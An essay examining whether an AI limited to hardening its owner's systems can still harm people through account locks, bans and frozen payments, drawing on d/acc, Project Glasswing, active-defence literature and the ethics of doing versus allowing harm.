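# Defensive Hardening and Action Against People: Can a Protective AI Do One Without the Other?

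## What does it mean to limit a protective AI to hardening its own systems?

A protective AI is an AI system assigned to defend computers, services or institutions against attack and abuse. Banks and email providers have run simple versions for years, such as fraud detectors and phishing filters. The newest models can read the source code of an operating system, find mistakes that an intruder could use, and help repair them. Attackers can use the same models, which is one reason to make defence an early job for powerful AI.

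A protective AI needs limits because a system that can protect a hospital's network can also use it to do damage. One possible limit is to confine the AI to hardening, which means making a system more difficult to attack or abuse, for example by fixing flaws, encrypting data or tightening access. The AI then works only on machines and software that its owner controls, and does not break into an attacker's computer or search for culprits.

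Limiting a protective AI to hardening its own systems is attractive mostly because the AI seems never to need a list of enemies. Repairing a flaw stops everyone who might have exploited it. Nobody has to trust the AI's opinion of particular people, and anyone who seized control of it would find no tools for pursuing opponents. If the AI makes a mistake, the likely result is a broken program.

### From differential technology to defensive acceleration

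The idea that protective technologies should get a head start is older than today's AI models. The online essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed differential technology, which meant advancing technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put more weight on advancing protective technologies in a November 2023 essay on techno-optimism. He called his version d/acc, or defensive acceleration, with the "d" also standing for decentralisation and democracy.

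Buterin's case for defence resembles the case for hardening. He argued that the more secure the internet becomes, the less reason anyone has to invade people's privacy to chase individual hackers, so good defence would replace action against people. In *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up, he described the aim as safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He worried that where attack is easier than defence, someone can step in as everyone's protector and then stay in power permanently.

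Buterin was writing about which tools people should build, and he preferred AI that works as a tool to highly autonomous AI. Letting a protective AI defend a hospital or a bank by itself goes beyond his proposal. The limit also matters much more in that case, because no person reviews each action before the AI takes it.

### Project Glasswing: repairing software

A large programme that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 comes close to pure hardening. It aims to find and fix flaws in critical software before attackers obtain models with the same skills. The launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access to an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for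 its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic also uses its models to find candidate flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. An outside security firm then tries to reproduce each candidate, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers write the fix, and users still have to install it. As of 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 37,966 candidates, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers in 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly without the independent check. They had released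 629 fixes that Anthropic knew of.

The partners' searches found far more, at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Repair has not kept pace. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported an outside count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found only 217 fixes. Anthropic had described the problem in May in its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding flaws had become easy, but checking and patching them still took human labour, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Hardening therefore does affect people, though it gives them extra work without placing them under suspicion.

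None of these steps requires a judgement about a user. The OpenBSD repair protects every machine that installs it and works the same way for every visitor to those machines.

Some work at the margins of Glasswing nonetheless goes beyond hardening systems. In the same progress report, Anthropic described how the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Stopping the transfer helped the customer, but it required a judgement about a specific payment in the customer's name, and a wrong judgement would have left the customer unable to pay.

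Access to the models raises a similar issue because, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), finding a flaw takes the same abilities as exploiting it. Its general models therefore block most security work, and they still sometimes block programmers who are only trying to write safe code. Professionals can apply for versions with fewer restrictions. CNA reported that Anthropic vets each member of the least restricted tier together with the US government. Even a programme for repairing software now involves deciding who may use the repair tools.

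### The "digital immune system": watching and responding

Other plans for protective AI include judgements about behaviour from the start. In *To defend against malicious AI*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Nouri (2025) called for models that train on large records of ordinary activity as well as on known attacks. Such a model learns what normal behaviour looks like, flags departures from it, and then acts to contain or neutralise the threat "before humans even know something is wrong".

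Nouri counts banks' fraud detectors and email providers' phishing filters as early versions. The proposal would extend them to power grids, where a model would detect abnormal voltages before equipment is damaged, and to DNA synthesis, where it would halt production if it found toxin genes in a requested sequence. On social media, models would flag coordinated bot activity. Nouri also points to a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems automatically found and patched software flaws.

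The word "defensive" covers several kinds of action here. Patching makes a program safer for everyone. Security specialists would call this passive defence, and direct action against a specific threat active defence. Containing a strange voltage affects a machine, but containing a strange card payment or DNA order means refusing a customer, at least for a while.

There are good reasons to combine hardening with monitoring. No patch helps a customer who has just given her password to a convincing caller. Repairs under Glasswing have also been slow, and an operator who knows of a flaw but has no fix yet will want to watch for intruders in the meantime. But adding monitoring gives up the main advantage of hardening alone, which is that the AI doesn't have to judge whose behaviour looks wrong. Nouri asks for rigorous testing, privacy safeguards and protection of the models against tampering,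 but proposes no remedy for people the system flags by mistake.

### A nurse logs in from abroad

Suppose a nurse is visiting her sister in a country she has never visited before. One evening she opens her laptop to check her shifts for the next week.

The hospital identifies her by her account, a record of her identity, her permissions and usually some of her past activity on its systems. To log in, she has to prove that the account is hers, normally with a password and often with a code from her phone as well. Her request carries an IP address, a number that identifies her internet connection so that replies can be sent back to it. The hospital can use the address to estimate which country she is in, but not to identify her reliably, because it changes when she travels and a whole household or office may share one.

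The incoming request reaches a firewall, a filter that lets traffic through or drops it according to rules. One of the rules may refer to a blocklist of people, accounts or addresses to refuse, and services often share these lists. The hospital can also quarantine a suspicious message, file or device, isolating it so that it does no harm while someone examines it. A quarantined laptop still switches on, but it cannot reach the rest of the network.

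The same protective AI guards the hospital, the nurse's email provider and her bank. It has no record of her being in this country, so it flags the login as a possible theft of her account. The suspicion is reasonable, because a criminal with her stolen password could have produced the same event, and locking the account quickly would then have protected her and her patients. The AI locks her hospital account, and on the same suspicion it can also lock her email and hold her card payments.

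The nurse owns the account, so the flag is a false positive, meaning that the system has wrongly judged a legitimate person or activity to be a threat. Glasswing produces false positives too. Outside firms reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and did not confirm 367 of them as real, and each of those took up a reviewer's time. In the nurse's case, the error harms the person the AI misjudged, and she may be the last to learn what went wrong.

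How many people end up in her position depends partly on how accurate the AI is and partly on the base rate, the share of users or events that are hostile. When almost everyone who logs in is honest, even an accurate detector can raise many of its alarms about honest people, because there are so many more of them to misjudge.

The AI has kept to its mandate by the test of ownership, because it changed an entry in the hospital's own database and touched nothing on the nurse's laptop. Buterin's 2023 essay, quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), suggests a stricter test. Buterin took attacking others broadly to mean doing "things that go against their interests, that they feel the need to react to". Losing access to her work account goes against the nurse's interests, and she will certainly react, at least by calling the help desk. Under this wording, a lock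 or a ban could count as an attack.

Buterin probably did not intend that result. In the same essay, he recommends tools for blocking people on social media and counts them as defence. His wording is also too broad to settle the matter, because a patch goes against the interests of any thief who was relying on the flaw. It does point to a difference in who has to respond, since honest users seldom notice a patch, while the nurse is bound to notice that she is locked out.

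Elsewhere Buterin did treat such refusals as a harm that results from poor security. In 2023 he complained about websites that turn away visitors who hide their IP addresses for privacy, and about protective measures that discriminate against entire countries. In *d/acc* he listed "debanking" (the withdrawal of banking services) and the locking out of large regions among the harmful things firms might do if the law made them liable for misuse of AI. He also suggested liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks during a catastrophe, to give them a strong reason to secure it. Owners under that pressure might also find it cheaper to refuse anyone who looks risky.

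The effect of this limit also depends heavily on what the owner owns. Nielsen remarked that Apple cannot put him in prison but can lawfully do "some pretty bad things", and that opting out of Apple, Google and Microsoft altogether is very hard in practice. For companies of that size, "our own systems" include the mail, files and phones of a large part of the population. For the nurse, the hospital's own systems are where she does her job. Limiting an AI to its owner's systems may therefore still allow it to act against people.

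## Which defensive measures act on a particular person?

Active defence sounds at first like the kind that acts on people, unlike passive defence such as patching. Both terms come from the military. In US air defence doctrine, hiding an aircraft or building a stronger shelter is passive, and shooting down or jamming an incoming missile is active. Denning and Strawser adapted these definitions to computers in *Active Cyber Defense* (2017), counting every protective measure short of direct action against a threat as passive. Encryption is passive because it makes a stolen file unreadable but does not prevent the theft.

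### Wrong passwords and closed ports

Their other examples show how small the difference between passive and active measures can be. A login page that rejects a wrong password is passive if it takes no further action against the person typing, who can keep guessing and may eventually succeed. If the page locks the account after three wrong tries, it has an active element, because this intruder can no longer get in through that account, at least for a while. The intruder can still try other accounts, and a thief who already has the right password never triggers the lock.

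Firewall defenses can also be passive or active. A computer receives internet traffic through numbered ports, each normally reserved for one kind of service. Closing an unused port is passive because it removes a weakness no matter who might have exploited it. If a monitoring system detects hostile traffic from one sender, it may change the firewall's rules to block that traffic. The firewall blocks traffic in both cases, but Denning and Strawser call the second active because the new rule responds to a specific threat.

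Active defence in this sense covers more than action on a person. It also includes antivirus software, which blocks malicious programs, and honeypots, which are decoy systems that lure attackers to where defenders can watch them. Honest users seldom notice either. For a protective AI, it is more useful to distinguish general measures, which apply to everyone who uses a system, from person-specific measures, which depend on a judgement about one person, account, device or address.

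The three-try lock also affects the account's owner, whom Denning and Strawser leave out of their example, because a stranger who guesses wrongly three times locks the owner out too. NIST, the US standards agency, warns of this in its digital identity guidelines. It requires services to disable a password or code generator after at most 100 consecutive failures, and the user must then link it to the account again. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a risk NIST weighed against the trouble of recovering an account. A limit of three would cut the chance to about 3 in a million, but would lock out many more people who had only mistyped.

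A related US control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, lets an organisation choose between a lock that expires, a lock that an administrator must release, and a delay before the next login attempt. According to the control, most automatic locks expire because a lock can itself deny people service.

*Account Access Removal*, published by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes locking or deleting legitimate users' accounts as a method of attack. A nurse loses access to her account whether an intruder locks it or a protective AI locks it by mistake.

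The catalogue also lists account locking separately from hardening. MITRE's *Harden* category has 55 entries, including software updates, encryption and multi-factor login, and MITRE describes hardening as work generally done before a system goes into operation. Account locking is one of 19 techniques in *Evict*, the category for removing an adversary from a network. On a strict reading, an AI limited to hardening could not have locked the nurse's account. But MITRE wrote the catalogue for engineers, not to set limits on an AI, and many people use "hardening" loosely to include any tightening of access.

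Even an account lock is only sometimes person-specific, depending on the rule that triggers it. MITRE's *Account Locking* explains that these rules can refer to periods such as weekends or a plant shutdown, to types of user, or to individuals. A factory that disables every worker's account over a holiday has made no judgment about any of them.

### Four ways to describe an active defence

Denning and Strawser describe active defences along four dimensions, which their Coreflood case helps to illustrate. Coreflood was a botnet, a network of more than two million infected computers that criminals controlled remotely and used to steal passwords and financial details. In April 2011 the FBI, the US Department of Justice and a non-profit organisation obtained a court order to replace the criminals' control servers with their own. Whenever an infected computer contacted the new servers for instructions,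 they sent the malicious program a command to stop.

- **Scope of effects.** A defence is internal if its effects stay on the defender's own network, and external if they reach other networks. Coreflood was mostly external. Sharing information about threats with outsiders also counts as external.
- **Degree of cooperation.** A defence is cooperative if the owner of the affected network knows about it and consents. The Coreflood operation was non-cooperative, because nobody asked the owners of the infected machines before stopping the program.
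- **Type of effects.** A defence may share information about a threat, collect more of it, block hostile activity, or pre-emptively neutralise the source. The Coreflood operation did all four.
- **Degree of automation.** A defence is manual if people must act at key steps, and automatic otherwise. In the Coreflood case the servers sent the stop commands automatically, but people had planned the operation and obtained the court order.

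By the same scheme, the lock on the nurse's account is internal, cooperative, blocking and automatic, which makes it look milder than the Coreflood operation in scope, cooperation and type. But the lock keeps the nurse from seeing her shifts, while the infected computers kept working normally after the Coreflood operation. The scheme doesn't capture this difference because it defines cooperation as the consent of the network's owner. The lock counts as cooperative because the hospital consented to it on its own network, whether or not the nurse did.

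Denning and Strawser assume that owners may carry out most defensive operations on their own networks, provided they break no laws and no agreements with customers or users. That is a reasonable starting point for a company fighting off malicious programs. It also means the nurse's protection depends largely on the law and on terms she probably did not negotiate.

Denning and Strawser acknowledge that "even internal defenses can raise ethical issues". For instance, people inside an organisation might complain that blocking their messages to outsiders violates their right to free speech. Blocking can also make businesses lose trade, stop more traffic than intended, or, in the worst case, interrupt a life-support system. In another example, several network owners agree to block an address that sends both hostile and legitimate traffic. Denning and Strawser suggest it might be better to block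 only the hostile traffic or work with the owner of the address.

Still, they regard such harm as the exception. A defence can often just delete hostile packets, the small units in which data travels, or divert them to a log, and then "Nobody is harmed". This is convincing when the packets carry an attack, but if the system has mistaken the nurse's login request for one, deleting it shuts her out.

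Automation makes such mistakes harder to catch. Denning and Strawser accept automation for many defences because attacks can move faster than any person can respond, although a human operator can take better account of the circumstances. But they say a defender should not automate a defence if doing so would create too great a risk of impermissible harm, even if the defence is useless without automation. Under that condition, the owner of a protective AI would have to estimate the harm from wrongful locks and refusals before letting the AI impose them on its own.

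### Why bans are missing from the debate on active defence

Bans and refusals barely feature in the policy debate about active defence. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a report from a task force convened by George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, shows why. It covers what American companies may do when hackers attack them. Its "gray zone" lies between passive defence, such as firewalls and patches, and offence, such as breaking into an attacker's computer to destroy data.

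The centre defined eleven techniques in this zone and ranked them by impact and risk. Sharing information and setting decoys rank low. Beacons, which are pieces of code hidden in a file that report back if someone steals it, rank higher, followed by botnet takedowns. "Rescue missions" into a thief's network to recover stolen data rank highest. The list does not include account bans, account locks or refused payments.

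These measures are missing because the centre followed the common practice of calling a defence passive if its effects stay entirely within the defender's own network. It counted blacklisting as passive. Its glossary defines blacklisting partly as invalidating a user's ID because of the user's "inappropriate actions", so that the ID no longer works even with the right password, which amounts to a ban. The centre therefore put a judgement about one named user in the same class as a software patch, although a block aimed at a specific hostile user would be active by Denning and Strawser's definitions.

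The classification makes sense given the task force's concern about the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. A company may break that law by following stolen data into someone else's machine, but it already has the authorisation it needs to edit its own list of users. The innocent third parties in the debate were mostly people whose computers an attacker had hijacked and who might suffer if a defender struck back.

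The centre said a defender should identify the hostile actor "with near certainty", by several credible methods, before using a gray-zone technique. This requirement does not apply to blacklisting, because it is a passive measure. A company would therefore need far better evidence to plant a beacon that might report from a stranger's computer than to cut off one of its own customers.

Nuala O'Connor, a co-chair of the task force, thought the report too permissive and added a separate statement. She wanted the law to draw the line at unauthorised access to another person's computer or network. Her main example was a Microsoft operation against two botnets that used no-ip.com, a service that helps people reach computers whose internet addresses change. The operation cut off 5 million people, whose sites were unreachable for two days. O'Connor put the collateral damage at 99.8 per cent. That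 limit would restrict many aggressive defences, but it would also leave bans unrestricted, since a service can ban someone without entering their computer.

### Twelve measures compared

The table shows what triggers each of twelve common measures and who or what it affects. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell people from automated programs. Deplatforming means removing a speaker or business from a service it uses to reach the public.

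| Measure | What triggers it | Who feels it | Is it reversible? | Does it leave the defender's systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Discovery of a flaw | The people who write and install the fix; users rarely | Yes, by restoring the old version | No |
| Encryption | A policy for all data or traffic | Users rarely, unless they lose a key | Yes for the owner; a lost key can make data unrecoverable | No |
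| Two-factor login for all | Every login | Everyone slightly; people without a working phone most | Yes, by offering another method | Only to send a code |
| Rate limit | Too many requests from one address or account | The sender and anyone who shares the address | Yes, usually by waiting | No |
| CAPTCHA | Every visit, or a visit that looks automated | The visitor, especially one who cannot see or hear the puzzle | Yes, by solving it | No |
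| Quarantine of traffic, a file or a device | Signs of infection or attack | The sender, the recipient or the device's user | Yes, after inspection, but the delay remains | No |
| Account lock | Failed passwords or unusual behaviour | The account's owner, as well as any intruder | Yes, by waiting or proving identity | No |
| Refused payment | A payment that looks fraudulent | The payer and the payee | The payer can try again, but may miss a deadline | No |
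| Ban | A judgement about a user's conduct | The user | Only if the service changes its decision | No |
| Deplatforming | A judgement about a speaker or business | The speaker or business, and its audience or customers | Partly; the audience may not return | No |
| Shared blocklist | A report from another service | The listed person, at every service that uses the list | With difficulty; each service must drop the entry | Yes, as information |
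| Botnet takedown | Evidence that criminals control a network of computers | The criminals, and sometimes many bystanders | Depends on the method | Yes |

Knowing that an AI has acted only on its owner's systems reveals very little about how it has affected people. Patches and bans both take effect on the defender's systems, but a patch inconveniences almost no users, while a ban can take away someone's livelihood. Defences that act on outside systems also vary in their effects. The Coreflood operation acted on two million computers belonging to other people, most of whom probably noticed nothing, while the no-ip.com operation cut off service to millions.

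A rule that confined a protective AI to those systems would prevent both botnet operations, and perhaps the sharing of blocklists, but would permit everything else in the table. The restriction is still worthwhile because mistakes outside the owner's network can affect people who never dealt with the owner, but it doesn't separate the patch from the ban. A rule based on triggers would come closer to separating them. Whether that is the best place to draw a line, and whether refusing someone service is a harm at all, would need separate arguments.

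Triggers have a weakness too, because the person who triggers a measure is not always the one it affects. *SoK* (2021), a review of research on users at particular risk online, notes that some people share account details with a trusted person who handles important tasks for them. Locking such an account also shuts out the helper.

IP addresses are worse in this respect, because many internet providers have too few and put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind one, usually without the customers knowing. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, examined how this affects people who use websites protected by the internet company Cloudflare. They trained a program to recognise shared addresses and compared how the websites treated these and other addresses.

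On average, 7 per cent of traffic from the shared addresses was automated, against 13.1 per cent for other addresses. Yet websites applied rate limits to the shared addresses three times as often. Giotsas and Fayed think the likely reason is that many legitimate users together look like one very busy visitor. Providers share addresses most heavily in Africa and parts of Asia, because organisations in North America and Europe received most of the available addresses decades ago. A rate limit on one address can therefore slow down a whole neighbourhood, even though neither the website nor its protective software has assessed the people who live there.

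### General measures exclude people too

General measures avoid judgements about individuals, but some people cannot meet their conditions. Two-factor login is a standard recommendation and stops many thieves who have only a password, but if it combines a password with a code from a phone, users need a working phone.

New Public's *The people who get locked out under ‘zero trust’* and Digital Government Hub's *Authentication + Accounts* each describe a man whom no system had flagged as suspicious. The first, George, is about sixty and lives in Austin, Texas, sometimes in a shelter and sometimes in a tent. His phone goes for long periods without power or mobile data. The second, a benefits claimant in Arizona called Chris in the report, sometimes could not recover his accounts because he could not afford phone service and so did not receive the text messages. Losing access to an account can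 leave someone in his position unable to pay the bills.

Anecdotes like these do not show how common the problem is, but Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK One Login* (2024) gives some figures from research for the British government's shared login system. Only 3 per cent of survey respondents had no device that could connect to the internet. Between 4 and 9 per cent of users lacked the evidence to prove their identity, and a larger proportion had trouble with security questions based on credit history, since they might have no mobile contract, credit card or loan. In a service with ten million users, 4 per cent would be 400,000 people. The figures also suggest that counting only people without a device underestimates the problem, as it would miss people like George and Chris, who both owned phones.

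In some cases a general measure excludes almost exactly the people that a targeted one would. *SoK* reports that Sudanese activists could not turn on two-factor login at one social media platform, because sanctions prohibited its system from recognising Sudanese phone numbers. Every user needed a phone number that the system accepted, and nobody with only a Sudanese number could supply one. The activists could still use their accounts, but without a protection that they probably needed more than most users. An owner could deliberately write a rule like this to keep out a particular group, and a protective AI that looked only for judgements about individuals would not object.

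Unlike a ban, exclusion by a general measure carries no accusation and does not follow the person to other services through a shared list. The owner can also foresee it by asking, before the measure starts, who will be unable to comply. But an appeal is of little use to George, because there is no mistaken judgement to correct. He needs another way to log in, such as printed codes or a staff member who can check his identity. Similarly, NIST already requires services that use fingerprints or face scans to always offer an alternative.

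## Is refusing someone service a harm or only a benefit withheld?

A ban can cost someone a livelihood, but a cheaper competitor can do that too, without acting against anybody. Someone who favours limiting a protective AI to hardening could therefore admit that refusals hurt people and still deny that the AI acts against them. The best version of this defence has three premises and a conclusion:

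1. An owner may decide who enters the owner's property, and a computer service is the owner's property.
2. Closing a door takes nothing that belongs to the person outside.
3. An owner who stays within that right and takes nothing from anyone only withholds a benefit, which is not action against them.
4. So blocking people is not action against them.

The argument that refusing service only withholds a benefit works well for a baker who turns away a customer after closing time. It is less convincing for some of the refusals that a protective AI would make. Suppose an email provider's AI rejects an honest man's application for an account because it resembles those of spammers. The same AI closes an account that an honest nurse has used for twenty years, and her bank's AI freezes money she has already deposited.

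### May an owner turn anyone away?

The first premise is most convincing for a private home. People need no reason to keep a stranger out, and they use much the same freedom when they block a stranger on social media. Freedom of association also covers a small forum that admits only beekeepers, or a web-hosting firm whose staff refuse to host a racist group's site.

This freedom does less to justify refusals by a company with hundreds of millions of customers whom its staff never meet, and it does almost nothing to justify a false positive. The email provider wants honest customers and would have accepted the man if its AI had judged him correctly, so his rejection doesn't reflect anyone's choice about whom to deal with.

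Criminologists have debated the same problem in protecting buildings. Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing places instead of reforming offenders. Its standard techniques include target hardening, such as fitting stronger locks, and access control, sometimes with guards who turn people away. Most of the debate had been about whether such measures work, but *Ethical and Social Perspectives on Situational Crime Prevention* (2000), a collection edited by Andrew von Hirsch, David Garland and Alison Wakefield, examined whether they are fair.

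Shopping centres are a difficult case because a company owns them but the public uses them much like a high street. In a chapter on exclusion, von Hirsch and Clifford Shearing treated a space as public in character if it was clearly designed for general public use, whoever owned it. On this view, a company that invites everybody in needs better reasons than a householder to keep somebody out. Von Hirsch and Shearing objected in particular to exclusion by profile, where guards turn away a person who fits the image of a troublemaker but has done nothing wrong.

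Excluding known offenders also faces what later writers call the agency objection. A guard who keeps out a former shoplifter assumes he will steal again and gives him no chance to choose otherwise. Locking a stockroom requires no such assumption, because it keeps every customer out. General and person-specific measures differ in the same way.

Banks and large email providers resemble shopping centres more than homes, since they advertise for customers and accept almost everyone who applies. They have a better excuse than shopping centres for refusing people on early signs of trouble, because a spammer may send a million messages before anyone looks, whereas a guard can follow a suspected thief around the shop. But someone shut out of an email account may lose access to twenty years of letters, and a shopper who is turned away does not usually lose anything comparable.

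*Crime Prevention by Exclusion* (Holmen, Petersen and Ryberg, 2025) noted that focused ethical discussion of exclusion was still missing even as cities used it more and more. The older debate still shows that the first premise needs a condition. An owner who opens a place to the public keeps a right to exclude people, but must be able to justify using it. Legal duties to serve limit some owners further.

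### Doing harm and allowing it

The other two premises depend on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which philosophers have studied mainly through cases of killing and letting die. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (Woollard, 2012) describes a rescue worker driving two badly injured men to hospital. On the way she sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. It seems permissible for her to drive on and save the two, but not to push a boulder onto Charlie to clear the road, although one man dies and two live in both cases. The usual explanation is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

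Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate in 1967, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in harm. Suppose a runaway cart injures someone at the bottom of a hill. Foot counted pushing the cart, or keeping it moving when it would have stopped, as doing harm. She counted taking away a rock that would have stopped it, or standing by, as allowing harm. She thought the difference mattered because rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to help.

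In 1989, Warren Quinn distinguished doing harm from allowing it in a different way. In his view, people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow harm when that contribution is a failure to act. Taking away the rock is an action, so it usually counts as doing harm.

Foot and Quinn would probably both say that the email provider only allowed whatever harm followed from rejecting the man, because it left him as he was, and that the bank did harm, because its freeze stopped payments that would otherwise have gone through. They might disagree about the closed email account. The provider removed the nurse's protection against missed messages and lost passwords, which Foot could call allowing harm and Quinn would call doing harm.

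Quinn's distinction is hard to apply to software. After a login, many services give the browser a token, a temporary pass that it must renew periodically. An AI can shut the nurse out by cancelling her token or by declining to renew it. Cancelling is an action and declining to renew is an omission, but she loses access either way, and an owner could design a system so that every block was an omission. Foot's account works better here because she recognised that an omission can do harm, as when an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up.

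### Who supplied the aid?

The owner's strongest philosophical support comes from *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan, 1993). In one of its cases, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter places a net below. If the person's enemy removes the net, he kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he only lets the jumper die.

McMahan argued that whether removing protection does harm or merely allows it depends on who provided the protection, whether it had begun to work and whether it was self-sustaining, meaning that it needed nothing more from the provider. Someone merely allows harm if they remove protection that they provided themselves and that either needs more from them or has not yet begun to work. In other cases, removing protection counts as doing harm.

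By this test, the email provider seems to be in the same position as the firefighter. It supplied the nurse's account and has to keep paying for storage, electricity and staff, so closing the account withdraws its own continuing aid. The bank has a weaker case because it supplied the payment service but not the money. It could withdraw its aid by closing the account and giving her the balance, whereas a freeze withholds money that she supplied.

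Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, found a problem in this test. McMahan holds that protection is not self-sustaining if it draws on resources that "properly belong to the Provider", even when it continues without anyone's effort. Persson and Savulescu replied that such resources are the ones the provider may rightfully use. McMahan therefore seems to classify some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible, although the classification was meant to help show whether they are permissible.

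The argument for blocking may be circular in the same way. If the provider does no harm because the servers are its own to withdraw, the third premise adds nothing to the first. Persson and Savulescu proposed asking what would have happened if the agent had made no decision at all. The nurse would still have her account, so the provider caused her to lose it. Where new accounts open automatically unless the AI objects, even the rejected man would have had one. Persson and Savulescu think causing a loss can be permissible, so neither result proves that the provider acted wrongly, but the provider can no longer defend a block by saying that it did nothing to anyone.

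### Who has a claim to the barrier?

Woollard brings in ownership differently. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019) restates a view from her 2015 book. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped behind a parked car that would stop it, and Bob drives the car away. On this view, Bob does harm if the car is Victor's but allows harm if the car is his own.

Removing a barrier generally counts as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim or the victim has some other claim to it that does not rest on need. Victor needs Bob's car because he is in danger, but this does not give him such a claim. A purchase or a promise could. Blair (2015) explains in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* that Woollard thinks nothing truly belongs to us unless others must leave it alone and we may usually keep it for ourselves.

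This fits the bank case well. In law, a deposit is normally a debt that the bank owes its customer, so the nurse may not own any particular banknotes, but she has a claim to be paid that doesn't depend on how badly she needs the money. With the email account, she has a strong claim to the letters and photographs she stored, but a weaker claim to have a company run a mailbox for her indefinitely, unless she has paid for it or the company has promised it.

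None of these philosophers was writing about online services, so the table applies their tests to cases they did not discuss.

| Test | Refusing a new customer | Closing a twenty-year-old email account | Freezing deposited money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot: how is the agent related to the harmful sequence? | Allowing | Probably allowing, if the company only removes its own support | Doing |
| Quinn: is the most direct contribution an action? | Allowing | Doing | Doing |
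| McMahan: who supplied the aid, and does it need more from them? | Allowing | Allowing for the service; probably doing for the stored letters | Doing |
| Woollard: who has a claim to the barrier? | Allowing | Doing for the stored letters; for the service, it depends on payment or promises | Doing |

The second premise therefore fails for frozen money and probably for letters locked in a closed account. It holds for the new customer, who has no money or letters in an account yet. A provider could also make the premise largely true in the nurse's case by letting her download her letters before it closes her account.

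The third premise is doubtful even when a refusal only allows harm. Woollard thinks allowing harm by acting is harder to justify than allowing it by doing nothing. Her earlier survey describes a man who takes his own net from under a falling person just to save its expensive frame from the heat, and many people would call that murder.

Other philosophers put removing a barrier in its own category. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm, and their studies found that ordinary people disagree about it. Woollard reports that people are much more likely to think someone did harm by removing a barrier if that person knew the injury would be severe and could have avoided it with little sacrifice. Keeping a mailbox readable for another month costs a large provider very little.

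Using an AI may weaken the owner's position further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Kamm has argued that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can. But some reasons for judging allowing harm more leniently than doing it depend on the agent's own point of view and may not apply to a machine without experiences. A rescuer may refuse to risk her life for a stranger, but a protective AI risks nothing of its own by leaving the nurse's account open. Any leniency must therefore be justified by the interests of the people it protects.

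### Worse off than what?

Calling a refusal a harm usually means that it leaves someone worse off than some baseline. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (Klocksiem 2022) discusses a leading view, on which an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. By that standard, even the rejected applicant is harmed, because he would otherwise have had an account. The standard counts too many things as harms, though. Robin would be better off if Batman gave him a new set of golf clubs, but Batman doesn't harm him by not doing so.

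A second baseline is what the person had before. The nurse had an account and usable money and now has neither, while the applicant has lost nothing. This matches the ordinary distinction between taking and not giving, but it leaves out people who start with very little. A man who has never had a bank account loses nothing when a bank refuses him, even if he then has no way to receive his wages. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, therefore counts both a loss of well-being and the presence of ill-being as harms. Unruh also separates harm from harming, so the man's bad situation does not by itself show that the bank caused it.

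A third baseline is what people expect. In her 2015 book, Woollard argued that an absence can be part of a harmful sequence if it goes against what people normally take for granted, as when an actor fails to appear. Losing an email account that has worked every day for twenty years seems to fit. The difficulty is that expectations change. Blair imagines a war zone where bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air have become routine. Woollard's account seems to imply that someone who detonates one there merely allows people to suffocate. By the same reasoning, a provider that closed accounts often enough would do less harm each time, because its customers had learned to expect it.

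Judging harm by what people expect can also require too much of an owner. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Doing and Allowing Harm* describes a town where everyone is expected at church on Sundays. A man who stays at home might then count as doing harm if something bad followed from his absence. Likewise, a company that has offered free email for years should not have to offer it forever because people are used to it.

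What people are owed is a firmer baseline for judging harm. The bank owes the nurse her money no matter how often it freezes accounts, and a provider that sold her ten years of storage owes her the remaining years. But we have to settle what each side is entitled to before we can use this baseline, so it cannot prove that an owner owes nothing to the people it blocks.

Wording can also shift the baseline without anyone noticing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a response to a disease that was expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as letting 400 die. Similarly, "the company no longer offers the nurse an account" and "the company has taken away her account" may describe the same act.

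### Consent and the protection of others

An owner could reply that the nurse agreed to this. Terms of service commonly let a provider suspend accounts, and consent can permit what would otherwise be interference. The reply is strongest for a short lock that protects the account holder herself. Most customers would want their bank to stop a thief before asking them about it, even if it occasionally made a mistake.

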